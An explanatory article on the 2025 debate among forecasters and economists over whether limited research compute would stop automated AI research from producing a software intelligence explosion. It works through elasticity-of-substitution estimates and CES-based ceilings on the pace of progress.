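# The 2025 dispute over whether compute bottlenecks block a software intelligence explosion

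## The claim, the objection and the exchange of 2025

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of accelerating progress in which AI systems improve AI software without any added hardware. In 2025 a small group of economists and AI forecasters argued over whether one could begin once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers. Skeptics held that AI research needs computer chips for experiments as well as researchers, so a fixed stock of chips would stall progress no matter how many automated researchers were added. Their opponents thought that a very large and capable automated workforce would find ways to make progress with the chips it had.

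The answer matters for policy, because software can change much faster than factories can turn out chips. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), pointed out that most proposals for governing AI work through hardware. Some would track stocks of chips, and others would require safety tests for systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Rapid software progress would soon put such yardsticks out of date. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI.)

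### Software, compute and the loop

In this debate "software" covers every source of AI progress except additional computing power, or compute. Forethought includes algorithms, training data, fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to a purpose) and scaffolding, the code around a model that lets it use tools or work through a task in stages. Software progress means getting the same AI capability from less compute. OpenAI found that the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that training efficiency for language models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Eth and Davidson considered this alongside the faster fall in the cost of running models and settled on a doubling time of about six months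 for both training and running efficiency. They thought this figure left out a good deal, including the methods that turned a text predictor into a useful assistant, and nobody knows how many doublings those methods are worth.

Software progress has two inputs, cognitive labor and research compute. Cognitive labor is the thinking that goes into research, whether people or AI systems do it. Research compute is the computing power a laboratory uses for experiments, as opposed to final training runs or serving users. A typical experiment trains two small models that differ in one design choice and compares the results.

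Until recently people supplied almost all the cognitive labor in AI research, and a laboratory could add to it only by hiring. If research were fully automated, the supply of labor would depend on the quality of the software. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, and Eth and Davidson estimated that the chips needed to train a leading model of early 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies once training was done. They expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. Better software would let the same chips run more copies, or more capable ones, which would look for the next improvement. The first systems able to do the job might be slow and need a lot of compute. If one needed thousands of seconds of computation to match a second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would amount to only a few thousand experts. But the compute required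 also falls as software improves.

A loop of this kind need not speed up, since each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary laboratory where a single AI researcher writes one paper a month and two papers double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers need a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps growing by half with each doubling, the doublings become so short that, in the model, infinitely many fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than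 twice as many papers as the one before.

The returns to research, written r, express this as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. At r = 1 the doublings come at a steady pace, above 1 they speed up, and below 1 they slow down. In the imaginary laboratory, r is about 0.6 in the fizzle and 1.7 in the explosion. Researchers can estimate r by comparing past growth in software efficiency with growth in the research effort behind it. But Eth and Davidson themselves point out that compute grew along with the number of researchers, so an estimate of r may credit the researchers with gains that came from added compute.

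### The objection

Davidson set out the sceptics' case in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Machine learning researchers cannot work out from first principles which ideas will succeed, so they run experiments, which require chips. A huge automated workforce could use those chips more efficiently, but only up to a point. Believers in the explosion might reply that research would still go very fast once every experiment was as efficient as possible. Sceptics answer that ideas get harder to find, so each further step needs more experiments than the last, and progress on a fixed stock of chips must then slow down.

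Economists usually make such an argument precise by starting from the difference between complements and substitutes. In a crew digging a trench, diggers and shovels are complements, because an eleventh digger has nothing to dig with if there are only ten shovels. Diggers and mechanical excavators are substitutes, because enough people with shovels can dig whatever one machine digs. The dispute is about whether cognitive labor and research compute are closer to complements or substitutes.

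Most real pairs of inputs fall between these extremes, and the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures where. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs shifts when their relative price changes by one percent. If diggers' wages rise by 1% relative to excavator rents, and contractors respond by using 0.7% more excavators per digger, σ is 0.7. Inputs are gross complements when σ is below 1, so a fixed supply of one caps output, and gross substitutes when σ is above 1, so one can stand in for the other. When σ equals 1, the case called Cobb-Douglas, output has no ceiling, but raising one input alone increases it less than raising both.

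Some participants use σ and others use ρ (rho), which describes the same property and equals 1 − 1/σ. Davidson uses ρ and rounds its value for σ = 0.7 to −0.4.

| σ | ρ | Relation of the inputs | Output when one input is fixed and the other grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | gross complements | stops at a ceiling |
| 0.7 | −0.43 | gross complements | stops at a higher ceiling |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | gross complements | stops at a much higher ceiling |
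| 1 | 0 | Cobb-Douglas | keeps growing, less than in proportion |
| 2 | 0.5 | gross substitutes | keeps growing, in the end nearly in proportion |

The loop depends on both r and σ. The returns to research, r, describe how quickly good ideas run out for a given research effort. The elasticity, σ, determines how much research effort a laboratory gains by adding a million automated researchers without adding chips. If σ is well below 1, a high r estimated from years when researchers and chips both increased is therefore poor evidence for an explosion.

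### The exchange

Before the dispute began, Forethought published *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (1 March 2025), based on interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies. Interviewers asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies thinking 30 times faster than a human, a 900-fold increase in cognitive labor. The main finding was that compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck.

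Later that month, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett set off the public exchange with an Epoch AI newsletter, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They mainly argued that AI would create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs rather than formal research, but they considered a "software-only singularity" as a possible exception. They rated this singularity about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input to research. They thought it far more plausible that research also needs data from experiments, and that the two inputs are complements to some degree. They granted that nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research, and used a figure of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing as a guide. They concluded that the singularity was unlikely by default, though they could not rule it out.

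Both authors thought broad automation could speed up economic growth perhaps tenfold, so they were not sceptical of AI in general. Erdil went on to co-found Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work. According to the notes for the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, he and his co-founder Tamay Besiroglu rejected the intelligence explosion but expected the economy to double every year or two.

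Eth, an AI forecaster, and Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, published their report on 26 March. They judged an explosion "at least decently likely" if hardware stayed constant and people did not intervene. They devoted a section to the compute objection and listed possible ways around it, such as smaller or better-designed experiments. They lowered their best guess for r because of the objection and called the matter an open question.

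Davidson's separate note on compute bottlenecks followed on 4 April, and he updated it on 18 May. He argued that estimates of σ from other industries transfer badly to AI research, that the true value is probably close to 1, and that a shortage of compute would therefore become a constraint only late in an explosion. He also posted the note on a forum as *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, describing it there as "thrown together quickly", and the comments changed his mind on one point. A reader objected that compute for AI experiments had grown by around eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in thirteen years while labor had grown far less, which would be hard to explain if the two were strong complements. Davidson found this "pretty compelling" against the simplest version of the model, but weaker against a version that counts near-frontier experiments,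 meaning those whose size is a set fraction, such as 1%, of the largest current training run.

On 16 May Epoch published *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post by Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab. Josephson (2025) asked whether the fast takeoff in the scenario *AI 2027* was possible, and suggested this might depend on whether a software intelligence explosion occurs.

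The first attempt to measure σ inside AI companies grew directly out of Davidson's note. Parker Whitfill, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Cheryl Wu, of Yale, posted it on a forum on 1 June. They released their paper, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), on 31 July and revised it on 16 August. They took no side because their results depended on the model. They estimated that labor and compute were substitutes when they counted raw compute, but complements when they counted near-frontier experiments.

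Later in the year, Whitfill and Epoch researcher Anson Ho argued in an Epoch newsletter that the existing data and models were too weak to settle the question and that experiments designed for the purpose would help most. In November, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a model in which algorithmic progress depends on compute investment in a way that rules out a software-only singularity. This is an assumption of their forecast, so it is not itself evidence against an explosion.

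The dispute was between individual researchers, not two institutes. The newsletters belong to Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* series, which carries a notice that posts reflect their authors' views and that Epoch does not necessarily endorse them. Whitfill has written both for the series and independently, and by June 2026 Wu had also co-written for it.

### What counts as an explosion

The parties did not all define a software intelligence explosion the same way. In their report, Eth and Davidson count any progress that keeps accelerating on fixed hardware, which in their model means r above 1. Whitfill and Wu require explosive growth in the quality of algorithms, meaning that the growth rate itself rises without bound.

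In his April note, Davidson instead used a threshold of at least five orders of magnitude of growth in effective training compute in under a year, with no new hardware. Effective training compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency, so on fixed hardware the whole gain has to come from software. Five orders of magnitude is a factor of 100,000, or a doubling about every 22 days for a year. At the six-month doubling time that he and Eth had used for recent progress, that gain would take more than eight years.

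These tests can give different results for the same course of events. Suppose doubling times get shorter for four months, software becomes a hundred times more efficient, and then a shortage of experiments ends the acceleration. Those months would be a brief explosion under Eth and Davidson's test but would not meet Davidson's threshold. A laboratory whose software efficiency doubled every three weeks throughout the year would meet the threshold without accelerating.

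The difference matters most when σ is a little below 1. In Whitfill and Wu's model, an explosion is then impossible, however high the ceiling, unless ideas get easier to find as software improves, which they consider implausible. For Davidson the height matters a great deal, because software might gain five orders of magnitude before the ceiling slows it much. Erdil and Barnett asked a question closer to his, how many orders of magnitude the loop could cover before it stalled, and at σ = 0.7 they estimated less than one. Even so, Davidson was unsure whether he disagreed with their overall conclusion, since he put the chance of an explosion by his own definition at only 10 to 40%.

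Progress could be fast even without an explosion. Eth and Davidson calculated that if r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes one month, each doubling would take about 35% longer than the one before. That would not be an explosion, but software would still improve about 30-fold in a bit under a year. They very roughly compared this with the yearly gain of the leading systems of early 2025 from better software, better chips and higher spending combined.

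## How a production model puts a ceiling on the speed of progress

Sceptics turn the shortage of chips into a number by putting σ into a production function, a formula that gives the output for any quantities of the inputs. The usual choice is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, in which σ stays the same whatever the ratio of the inputs. Economists mostly apply it to a country or an industry, with labor and physical capital as inputs and goods as output. In his note for Forethought, Davidson applied it to AI research:

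Y = [a K^ρ + (1 − a) L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is research compute, L is cognitive labor, and Y is the pace of software progress. Each is scaled so that today's level is 1, so Y = 3 means that software improves three times as fast as it does now. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labor. Davidson used 0.5.

### Where the ceiling comes from

The formula is easiest to understand when ρ is −1. With a at 0.5 it reduces to 2/(1/K + 1/L), which describes a job with two stages of equal length. Suppose a researcher spends half of every project thinking and the other half waiting for experiments to finish. Faster thinking could make her at most twice as fast, because the experiments would still take as long as before. Values of ρ closer to zero describe research in which thinking can replace some of the waiting, for instance because a careful researcher needs fewer experiments.

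If compute stays at today's level, K is 1 and K^ρ is also 1. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labor grows, so the labor term disappears and the general ceiling is a^(1/ρ). With a at 0.5 and ρ at −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5 to the power −5, or 32. Davidson calls this the maximum speed, meaning that software could improve at most 32 times as fast as today, however many AI researchers a laboratory added and however clever they were.

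| ρ | σ | Maximum speed when a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | about 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | about 102 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | no ceiling |

These figures are Davidson's, except for the σ column. He had heard that economists' estimates of ρ ranged from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the maximum speed between 2 and 100. The manufacturing estimate that Erdil and Barnett used gives a maximum of about 6 with Davidson's rounded ρ, and about 5 if σ is exactly 0.7.

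The rounding matters little at that end of the table, but the ceiling becomes extremely sensitive to σ as σ approaches 1. With equal weights, it is 5 at σ = 0.7, 16 at 0.8 and 512 at 0.9. An estimate of 0.8, give or take 0.1, would be respectably precise by the standards of the field, but it would still leave a range of about 5 to 500 for the ceiling.

### How soon the ceiling is felt

A ceiling of 32 matters little if a laboratory never gets near it. The next table shows the pace of progress at different levels of cognitive labor, with compute unchanged and equal weights. The numbers are calculated from the formula and do not come from Davidson's note.

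| Cognitive labor, compared with today | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.1 | Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 20 | 66 | 316 |
| without limit | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 | no ceiling |

Davidson thought ρ was most likely between −0.2 and 0. He said the difference between those two values matters little while AI labor is one to three orders of magnitude larger than the human contribution, but he expected it to matter a great deal once AI labor is about five orders of magnitude larger.

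The two values give similar results for the first order of magnitude. With ten times the labor, progress runs 2.8 times as fast under the lower value and 3.2 times as fast under the higher one. The difference is arguably no longer minor at 100 times the labor, where the lower value reduces the speed by two fifths, and at 1,000 times the gap is a factor of three. That gap is hard to dismiss because the early pace of a feedback loop affects everything after it, though it may have looked minor next to the factor of 16 at 100,000 times.

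In the first row of the table, after a tenfold increase in labor, the pessimistic and Cobb-Douglas columns differ by less than a third. At that early stage of automation, a laboratory would have to measure its own speed-up very accurately to tell a ceiling of 6 from no ceiling.

The table also shows whether progress could reach Davidson's threshold of five orders of magnitude in a year. Erdil and Barnett, in their newsletter for Epoch AI, estimate that software currently improves by a factor of 3 to 4 per year, so reaching the threshold would require an average pace roughly 8 to 10 times today's. That is impossible if the ceiling is 5 or 6 times today's pace. With ρ at −0.2 and equal weights, it is possible but takes roughly 350 to 1,000 times today's cognitive labor, compared with 70 to 110 times in the Cobb-Douglas case. These figures leave out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas,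 so the real requirement would be higher.

### The weight on compute

Nearly all of the 2025 argument was about ρ. Davidson mentioned in passing that the weight a was less important for his purposes, and he kept it at 0.5 throughout. But the ceiling is a^(1/ρ), and the exponent is large when ρ is close to zero, so a modest change in a greatly changes the ceiling.

| Weight on compute (a) | Ceiling at ρ = −0.4 | Ceiling at ρ = −0.2 | Ceiling at ρ = −0.1 |
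|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 | 412 | about 169,000 |
| 0.5 | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 2/3 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 58 |

At ρ = −0.2, raising a from a half to two-thirds cuts the ceiling from 32 to about 7.6. Lowering σ from 0.83 to 0.75 would have about the same effect. A ceiling of 7.6 is just short of the pace needed for five orders of magnitude in a year, which is Davidson's threshold for an explosion. So a laboratory with a value of ρ in Davidson's preferred range could still miss his threshold, only because compute has a larger weight than he assumed. This too is arithmetic from the formula, and nobody in the original exchange seems to have pursued the point.

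Each of the three weights has some basis. The middle one is Davidson's working assumption. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a Cobb-Douglas formula for research in general. It gives cognitive labor a weight of 0.7, leaving 0.3 for everything physical, because US National Science Foundation data suggest that labor accounts for about 70% of research and development spending. In the same passage, it cautions that cognitive labor is not the same thing as human labor. AI companies are also unusual among research organisations because they spend so much on chips. Ho and Whitfill's newsletter, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, puts the weight on compute at about two-thirds.

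Compute's share of research spending is a rough guide to a. With both inputs set to 1, a is the percentage by which progress would speed up today if a laboratory had 1% more compute. A company that spends its research budget sensibly will keep buying chips until the last dollar spent on them adds as much to progress as the last dollar spent on researchers. Compute's share of the budget should then roughly equal a. But companies may well not be that sensible, or may hire researchers partly to impress investors.

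The weight on compute matters even without a ceiling. In the Cobb-Douglas case, if that weight is two-thirds, the pace of progress grows only as the cube root of labor, so 1,000 times the labor gives 10 times the speed, compared with 32 times at equal weights. When Ho and Whitfill made this kind of adjustment, the returns to research fell by a factor of about three, to below 1.

### Is either input already scarce?

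Equal weights assume that laboratories today could use more researchers and more chips about equally well. A reader of the forum copy of Forethought's note disputed this with a thought experiment. It involves a laboratory with all of today's compute but only one researcher, Bob, who is as able as a typical employee but thinks ten times more slowly. Someone in that world could do Davidson's calculation with ρ at about −0.4 and conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers would speed progress up only about fourfold, yet real laboratories already work far more than four times faster than Bob.

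The example uses the wrong weight on compute, a. Bob has more chips than he could ever use, so an extra 1% of compute would do almost nothing for him, and his a is close to zero. In Davidson's own formula, if ρ stays at −0.4 and labor is cut to a thousandth of today's level, the effective weight on compute falls from 0.5 to about 0.06. An unlimited supply of labor would then speed progress up more than 1,000-fold, mostly by catching up with the present.

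Davidson's defence was that neither input is a hard bottleneck now. Laboratories pay very high salaries for the best researchers, and researchers keep asking for more compute, so both must still add a good deal at the margin. This seems reasonable, and it rules out compute weights (a) near 0 and near 1. But it cannot distinguish a weight of one-half from two-thirds, and at ρ = −0.2 the ceiling is about four times as high at one-half. If laboratories were already rather short of chips, with a at 0.8, the ceiling would be about 3.

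The reader's deeper objection was that the CES formula is symmetric. When ρ is below zero, a fixed workforce caps the gains from extra compute just as fixed compute caps the gains from extra workers. A laboratory with today's staff and an abacus could have used the formula to conclude, wrongly, that modern chips would hardly help. Anyone who believes in a low ceiling on the gains from extra labor therefore has to explain why a similar ceiling did not stop the gains from the enormous growth in compute, or use a formula without this symmetry.

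### What Epoch's claim could mean

Erdil and Barnett wrote that an elasticity of 0.7 would make a software-only singularity "fizzle out after less than an order of magnitude of improvement in efficiency". They did not show the calculation, and Davidson said he was not sure where the figure came from. In his reconstruction, an elasticity of 0.7 implies a maximum speed of about 6, so progress could never become fast enough for an explosion. As progress neared that speed, the growing difficulty of finding ideas would slow it down.

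This captures the spirit of the objection, but a maximum speed of 6, which is less than an order of magnitude, limits how fast software improves. The newsletter's claim is about the total improvement, an order of magnitude of efficiency. If software now improves fourfold in a year, five times that pace for a year would improve it about a thousandfold, so a ceiling on speed cannot by itself establish the newsletter's claim.

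Suppose AI researchers take over with a workforce equivalent to the human one, and their number then grows in proportion to software efficiency while compute stays fixed. If labor and compute have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.7, 1% more labor initially raises research effort by 0.5%, but by only 0.27% once software is ten times more efficient. Progress keeps accelerating only while this gain, multiplied by the returns to research, r, exceeds 1%. So acceleration never starts if r is below 2, and it ends before software has improved tenfold unless r is above about 3.7.

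Read this way, the newsletter's claim holds for any r below 3.7, given equal weights. But the claim is only that acceleration would end. Software would keep improving after that, and for a time much faster than before automation. The result also depends heavily on ρ. At r = 3, the acceleration stops after a fivefold improvement if ρ is about −0.43 (σ = 0.7), but after a 32-fold improvement if ρ is −0.2.

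### From a ceiling to a forecast

Davidson treats the output of the CES formula as the pace of progress. Whitfill and Wu instead use the formula to calculate research effort from compute and labor. They then raise effort to a power λ of at most 1, because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. If λ were 0.5, a ceiling of 32 on effort would mean a ceiling of less than 6 on the pace of progress. In their model, ideas also get harder to find as software improves, so the pace starts to fall once effort stops growing. For both reasons, Davidson's table probably makes a software intelligence explosion look more plausible than it should.

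*Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process*, a forum post, objects that CES is static. The function describes how the inputs available in one period combine in that period, whereas in an explosion each period's discoveries change the next period's inputs. For example, better software might let the same chips run more experiments, and then K would not stay at 1. The post quotes the economist Peter Pedroni as agreeing "completely" that CES is not appropriate here, but the argument doesn't require going that far. As the post also notes, a modeller can put a CES function inside a model of accumulating ideas, and Whitfill and Wu do this.

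The ceiling may also rise. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as many complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. Even with unlimited AI labor, these human tasks limit research capacity, but the limit rises as AI learns to do more of them. At the paper's elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.61, the maximum is about 6 times the research capacity of the human workforce alone when AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times when it can do 90%. Growth in the model can accelerate without end even with σ well below 1, provided the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks fast enough and AI labor also becomes cheap enough.

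Tadepalli's result does not answer Erdil and Barnett, because compute in his model runs the AI researchers, and he explicitly leaves out shortages of compute for experiments. His mathematics would apply to such shortages only if laboratories kept finding ways to do a growing share of their work without experiments.

Growth can accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating whether the ceiling is fixed or moving. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, treat such growth spurts as a likely case because the gain from better AI weakens as compute, people or data run short. They add that even a temporary acceleration would be notable. A ceiling of 32 on the pace of progress would still allow a very large acceleration.

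## What measurements from manufacturing and the wider economy show

The σ of 0.7 that Erdil and Barnett borrowed from American manufacturing comes from a 2014 working paper by the economists Ezra Oberfield, now at Princeton University, and Devesh Raval, of the US Federal Trade Commission. The finished study, *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021), examined why the share of manufacturing income going to workers had fallen since 1970 and did not concern research laboratories.

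### How the factory estimate works

Measuring σ is difficult because wages and technology change together. If wages rise for twenty years and factories buy more machines per worker, their owners may be replacing workers who have become expensive, or engineers may have invented machines that would have sold well at any wage. Oberfield and Raval cite a 1978 proof that records of output, inputs and what an extra unit of each input adds cannot separate these explanations on their own, so economists need wage differences unrelated to technology.

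Oberfield and Raval compared US manufacturing plants in the same industry across commuting zones, which are clusters of counties whose residents mostly work within the cluster. Plants in high-wage zones pay more for labor than plants in low-wage zones, but both can buy the same machine at about the same price. The data came from the 1987 to 2007 rounds of the US Census of Manufactures, which covers more than 180,000 plants every five years. Zones with high wages in 1990 nearly always still had them in 2000, so plants had had time to adjust to local wages.

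The estimates of σ come from how each plant's ratio of capital spending to wage spending varied with the local wage. If σ were 1, plants facing 10% higher wages would use 10% more capital per worker, and the ratio would stay the same. If σ were 0.5, they would use only about 5% more, and wages would take up a larger share of costs. The estimates were between 0.3 and 0.5, depending on the year.

Wages might be high in some places because workers there are more skilled or factories use different technology, which would push the estimate towards 1. Oberfield and Raval therefore isolated wage differences that had other causes. One version used national booms in industries other than manufacturing, which raise wages most where those industries cluster. Another used climate and landscape, since people accept lower pay to live somewhere pleasant. The estimates stayed between about 0.3 and 0.6.

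A whole sector can substitute more easily than the plants in it. When wages rise, goods from highly automated plants become relatively cheap and customers buy more of them, so the sector uses more capital per worker even if no plant changes its methods. In the simplest version of the model,

σ(sector) = (1 − χ) σ(plant) + χ ε

ε is the elasticity of demand, which measures how readily customers switch to a cheaper plant's goods. The index χ (chi) measures how much plants differ in their mix of capital and labor, from 0 if they all use the same mix to 1 if some use only capital and the rest only labor.

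In 1987, σ inside plants averaged 0.43 and χ within industries averaged about 0.1. The demand term, adjusted for spending on materials, averaged 2.9. The formula then gives 0.9 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 2.9, or about 0.68, which matches Oberfield and Raval's industry average. When they included switching between industries, the figure for manufacturing as a whole was 0.72.

The 0.7 that Erdil and Barnett cited matches the published result for 1987, but the published study gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7 and a downward trend. When Oberfield and Raval let every component vary by year, the estimate fell from 0.72 in 1987 to 0.54 in 2007, and about half of the fall came from customers becoming less willing to switch. They also calculated lower and upper bounds that allow for plants opening and closing, which averaged 0.35 and 0.65 across years. The 0.7 is therefore high by the standards of the published study,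 and using the 2007 value instead would lower the ceiling on software progress from about 5 to a little over 2.

### Other estimates of capital-labor substitution

Most surveys put σ at or below the factory figure. Chirinko (2008) reviewed decades of work in *σ: The Long and Short of It* and judged that the evidence favored a value between 0.40 and 0.60. In a later working paper, Chirinko and Mallick filtered temporary fluctuations out of their data and estimated σ at 0.40. Including the fluctuations lowered their estimate by 40 to 70%, so studies that rely on short-lived changes probably understate σ.

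Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, pooled 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. They put the long-run elasticity for the whole US economy between 0.45 and 0.87, and rejected the Cobb-Douglas case, σ = 1, throughout. Most estimates for single industries did not differ significantly from the one for the whole economy, which suggests that manufacturing is fairly representative.

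A few well-known studies instead put σ above 1. In 2014, Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated it at 1.25 from changes in the price of capital across countries, and Thomas Piketty gave figures from 1.3 to 1.6. If σ were that high in AI research, a shortage of chips would not cap progress.

*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021), the largest survey, suggests that such high values come partly from the methods and partly from what researchers choose to report. It collected 3,186 estimates from 121 published studies. With each study weighted equally, the average elasticity of substitution was 0.9, close enough to 1 to make Cobb-Douglas look like a reasonable approximation. About a fifth of the estimates exceeded 1.

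Gechert and colleagues then looked for publication bias. An economist who gets a negative σ knows that something is wrong and tries another specification, but an estimate that is too high by the same amount is harder to recognize as wrong. Imprecise studies should err equally in both directions. If researchers drop the low errors and keep the high ones, the less precise estimates will be higher on average, which is the pattern they found. Correcting for this bias lowered the average to about 0.5.

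Gechert and colleagues reduced it further, to 0.3, by giving more weight to the methods they considered best. Most of this second reduction came from preferring comparisons between industries to comparisons between countries, and from preferring studies that use data on how firms respond to the price of capital as well as to wages. The upper end of their 95% confidence interval is 0.6. They admit that judgments of best practice are subjective, so the correction for publication bias is the safer part of their result. Their data contain only published studies found by August 2018, which excludes Oberfield and Raval's paper, so the two sources support each other fairly independently.

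The following table converts these estimates into ρ and a ceiling on the pace of software progress, giving labor and compute equal weight. The last two columns are calculations from the CES formula. None of these economists applied their figures to AI.

| Estimate | σ | ρ | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oberfield and Raval, US manufacturing | 0.5 to 0.7 | −1 to −0.43 | 2 to 5 |
| Chirinko, survey | 0.40 to 0.60 | −1.5 to −0.67 | 1.6 to 2.8 |
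| Knoblach and colleagues, US economy, long run | 0.45 to 0.87 | −1.22 to −0.15 | 1.8 to about 100 |
| Gechert and colleagues, uncorrected average | 0.9 | −0.11 | 512 |
| Gechert and colleagues, corrected for publication bias | 0.5 | −1 | 2 |
| Gechert and colleagues, preferred methods | 0.3 | −2.33 | 1.3 |
| Karabarbounis and Neiman, across countries | 1.25 | 0.2 | none |

In his note for Forethought, Davidson used a range for ρ that he had heard. It almost exactly matches the range that Knoblach and colleagues' figures give in the table, so it is very probably their result. But it is a range for an average, and individual estimates vary far more widely. Gechert and colleagues' preferred value is well below the range. The range is also for the long run, which doesn't fit well with Davidson's argument that most estimates cover short periods and that estimates over longer periods are higher.

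### From factories to AI research

In their newsletter for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett began by claiming that AI research needs experimental data as well as cognitive effort. They observed that AI had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress of the kinds of software they compared, each around three- to fourfold a year. They acknowledged that this suggests compute matters but cannot show that it is a complement to effort. It is also only one case, and a field that attracts money for chips will also attract talented people. The claim that AI research needs experiments isn't very controversial, though, since Davidson also accepts that experiments take compute.

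They then turned to the rest of the economy. Inputs elsewhere are commonly complements, so without a good estimate for AI research, it is reasonable to expect complements there too. The surveys make this argument stronger than it was in the newsletter, because it no longer depends on one study of factories. But the evidence comes from industries and whole economies that produce goods and services, while a laboratory produces ideas and its capital is computing power rather than buildings and presses.

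The argument that the loop would stall before software became ten times more efficient needs a particular value of σ. The economic literature supports σ being below 1 much more firmly than it supports any exact value. A σ below 1 is practically enough to rule out an explosion as Whitfill and Wu define it, but under Davidson's threshold, some values in Knoblach and colleagues' range allow an explosion and others rule it out.

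Erdil and Barnett also offered indirect evidence. Programmers have been automating research work for decades, first with software libraries and more recently with language models, and scientists have acquired plenty of labor-saving equipment, yet scientific progress has not accelerated sharply. They took this as a sign that research tasks are fairly strong complements to one another, but conceded that it does not directly measure the relation between research effort and experiments. It could equally mean that the tasks automated so far were a small part of the job.

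They described the evidence overall as low-quality, and acknowledged that AI research might be an unusual part of the economy with a σ of 1 or more. But they argued that someone with no measurement of AI research should start by assuming that it resembles the cases economists have measured, unless there is a reason to think otherwise.

### How well the estimates transfer

Davidson listed several reasons, roughly from least to most important. The first was the ordinary difficulty of measuring σ, including confounding factors and poor data. Oberfield and Raval designed their method around the best known of these problems, and most of the errors that economists have identified make σ look too high. Publication bias, comparisons between countries, and local differences in skill or technology all have this effect, while temporary fluctuations make σ look too low. Messy data are therefore a weak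 reason to expect a higher σ.

But they are a reason to be less certain, and uncertainty alone helps Davidson's case because the ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1. A forecaster who thinks the manufacturing estimate might be off by 0.2 in either direction should put substantial probability on a ceiling too high to matter for a long time.

The estimates also come from a narrow range of conditions. Davidson notes that the ratio of labor to capital typically varies only about twofold in the data, whereas a software intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. He calls this extrapolation "truly heroic". The problem is worse for the factory study than he suggests. With a σ of 0.45 inside plants, wages would have to be more than four times higher in one region than in another to produce a twofold difference in capital per worker. Wage gaps between American regions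 are far smaller, so the study probably estimates σ from differences of some tens of percent.

Over such a range the choice of σ barely affects output. If a factory doubled its labor and kept its capital fixed, output would rise 1.38-fold with σ at 0.7 and 1.41-fold in the Cobb-Douglas case. Economists can still tell the cases apart by looking at how firms divide their spending. But the ceiling depends on what happens at ratios of labor to capital that no factory has approached. Oberfield and Raval define σ as the response to a small change in prices, and they deliberately assume no formula for manufacturing as a whole. The CES function adds the assumption that σ stays the same at every ratio.

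This is a good reason to distrust the ceiling of 5, which could be too high or too low. Substitution might get harder as laboratories use up the easy ways of saving compute, or easier as very cheap labor makes new methods worthwhile. Davidson concluded only that we should be wary of the figures.

He also expected a higher σ because, he argued, economists' estimates describe what happens when firms have more workers, not when workers become smarter or think faster. This is not quite true of Oberfield and Raval, who measure labor by the wage bill, so someone who earns twice as much because she produces twice as much counts as two workers. In effect they treat greater ability as more labor, and in the CES formula output has the same ceiling however much labor is added.

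Greater ability helps Davidson's case if it does something that adding more researchers can't. A better researcher may choose more revealing experiments and so get more information from each chip, which works like extra compute in the formula. If better judgment doubled what a laboratory learned from each experiment, the ceiling would double too. This seems plausible for research but has few parallels on a production line. Davidson also mentions a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best. If that guess is even roughly right, a fivefold ceiling on the speedup from unlimited labor must be too low. Thinking speed is a weaker argument, because a faster thinker still has to wait for the experiment to finish.

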